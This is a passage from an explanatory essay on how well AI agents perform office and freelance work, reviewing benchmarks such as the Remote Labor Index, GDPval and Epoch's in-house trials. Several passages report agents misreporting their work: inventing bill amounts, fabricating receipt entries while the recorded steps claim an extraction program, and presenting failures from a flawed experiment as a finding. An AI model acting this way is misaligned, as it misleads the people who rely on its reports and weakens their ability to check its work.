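The agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.94 with GPT-4o. Even at $2.39, trying the agent first would save money if checking its work cost nothing and it succeeded more than about one time in ten (2.39/24.79 = 9.6%). But to catch the invented amounts, someone would have to reread all the bills, which is most of the task.

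Sharing a task between a person and an agent can work better. In one trial, Manus couldn't find the right files in a folder. After a person found them, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. Freelancers who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower. The last figure is very weak evidence, because only about a dozen of the 48 freelancers used AI at all, and only about three of them had it do the whole task.

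These agents date from mid-2025, and newer ones are much better at reading documents and operating office software. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents approach office work than of how well they do it now.

### What people without programming experience achieve

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggests that people don't need to be programmers to supervise agents that do office work by writing code. The study used a model to infer users' occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, which was possible in about 70% of sessions, and to judge whether each session achieved what the user wanted. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or explicit confirmation from the user.

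| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that produced code, software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| Sessions that produced code, other occupations | 29% | 88% |
| All sessions, novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
| All sessions, intermediate users to experts | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. In the study's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she knows exactly which rules a reconciliation program must apply and notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. The shop's accountant would show the same kind of knowledge by telling the agent to look for May's missing payments in the June file.

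Expertise also helped when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a user needs a working knowledge of the field more than mastery.

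Part of this pattern may come from the method. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A user may therefore look more expert because the session is going well. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, subjects and estimated value, but this does not solve the problem. The users from other fields had also chosen to try a coding tool, so they may be unusually comfortable with technology.

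The larger difficulty for office work is that much of the hard evidence came from software. A lawyer can have Claude write a program that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts. The program may pass all its tests and still fail to check for the most important clause, because nobody thought to include it. The study shows that people can get working programs without knowing how to write them, but it does not show that the legal or financial work they did with those programs was right.

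### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete entire jobs. It uses 240 projects, most of which the researchers bought from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200.

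Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues first considered a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. But judges agree more easily when nearly all the work is plainly inadequate, and the researchers expect agreement to fall as agents improve.

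In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard, or about 6 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that completes 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to the results in *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from mid-2026 for coding agents on other work, such as video editing and 3D design. The models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with an added tool for seeing and operating the screen, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, almost four times the previous best.

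Some of that increase came from a more generous test set-up. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a limit of $30 in the original set-up. A second agent also inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

A program could have caught many of the agents' failures in 2025. About 18% of their submissions had corrupted, empty or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. But 46% were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and a program cannot easily measure quality.

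Other faults are hard even for a person to see. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it for one project. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model supposedly shown in the picture was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to discover this. An agent that the Center for AI Safety tried as a judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas people accepted 6.25%. The agent still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

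The length of a task also matters less in this work than in software. Agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A time horizon would therefore be of little use in predicting which freelance jobs an agent can do.

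The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting months to see a result. It also leaves out back-end development, the programming behind a website, because judges could not easily evaluate it in their web browsers. The 41.3% therefore applies to projects that one person can complete from a written brief, and is not the share of remote jobs that an agent could take over.

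A real client would also find the work harder to judge, because they would have only the agent's version. The evaluators in the original study took an average of 11.4 minutes with the professional's version beside the agent's. At the November rate, the client would have to reject more than half of what the agent produced.

### Documents that professionals compare

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses smaller and more clearly defined tasks. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other members of the same occupation compared unlabeled results from models and people, spending more than an hour on each comparison. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

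At about the same time, agents completed no more than 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. Part of the difference is that the index includes a lot of video, 3D design and other work that models found hard. GDPval also supplies all the context in advance and excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, specialised commercial software or communication with other people. In ordinary jobs, people often have to work out what the task is before doing it, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

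One of their experiments shows a weakness of making documents with code. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which a person would have noticed immediately. When the researchers told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them, the share of attempts in which it looked at its work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. An agent can therefore learn to check the appearance of its work as it checks code, although most of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors.

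Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval should not have chosen fields by their share of the economy. Their newer benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as law, finance, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. This is only one ranking, but it suggests that the best coding agent is not necessarily the best at other professional work.

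Tests at a single workplace can include more of the context that GDPval leaves out. The research group Epoch AI gave agents tasks that its own staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

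One failure combined the two. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, but it limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A program could have counted the empty answers correctly without showing that the experiment was faulty.

Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees either. However, Epoch has partly automated making basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Epoch could delegate that step without also delegating the research that the charts describe.

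### When the process is part of the work

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI at work, raised the more basic objection that coding tools treat the final product as the truth, while much knowledge work depends on the process. Better benchmark scores would not resolve this objection, because most benchmarks also measure only the product.

The tools' assumption suits software fairly well. The shop's customers use the current version of its program and do not care how many attempts it took to correct the delivery rule. The accountant's report is different because the owner may ask in August why the shop wrote off 200 euros in May, and the accountant then has to know who looked into the four orders and what they found. By going through the payments every month, she may also notice that unpaid parcels always leave on the same day of the week, a pattern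 nobody had asked the agent to look for. When two departments spend a week arguing over a budget, they may reach an agreement as well as produce a spreadsheet.

Code can preserve part of the process better than ordinary office software does. The agent's program shows exactly how it matched the orders, and anyone can run it again, whereas a person who corrects cells by hand may leave no trace. But a description of the agent's work can be wrong. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed one agent's steps, the list included writing a program to extract data from five receipts, but the agent had made up five entries. An accountant would have to read the program or compare the entries with the receipts to discover this.

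The accountant could also keep the parts of the process that matter to her. The agent could match the 4,000 orders while she investigates the four that nobody paid for. Claude Code users already tend to divide work this way, making most of the decisions about what to do and leaving the agent to decide how. This answers Mollick's objection well, but it narrows the original claim, because the agent takes over only some steps of the accountant's job and she still needs to know enough to choose which ones.

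For some work, the buyer wants only the product. A shop that commissions an animated advertisement needs a good video and doesn't need to know how to animate. Progress on the Remote Labor Index is strong evidence that agents are becoming able to do such work. It is weaker evidence about office work, because the researchers chose projects that a client could hand over with a brief and a folder of files.

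Mollick (2026) has since become more impressed by what the models can produce. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He no longer sees simple errors as the main weakness. But his definition leaves out dealing with other people, and he points out that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. Even if the agent matches every payment correctly, someone at the shop still has to talk to the warehouse and decide what to do about the four customers.
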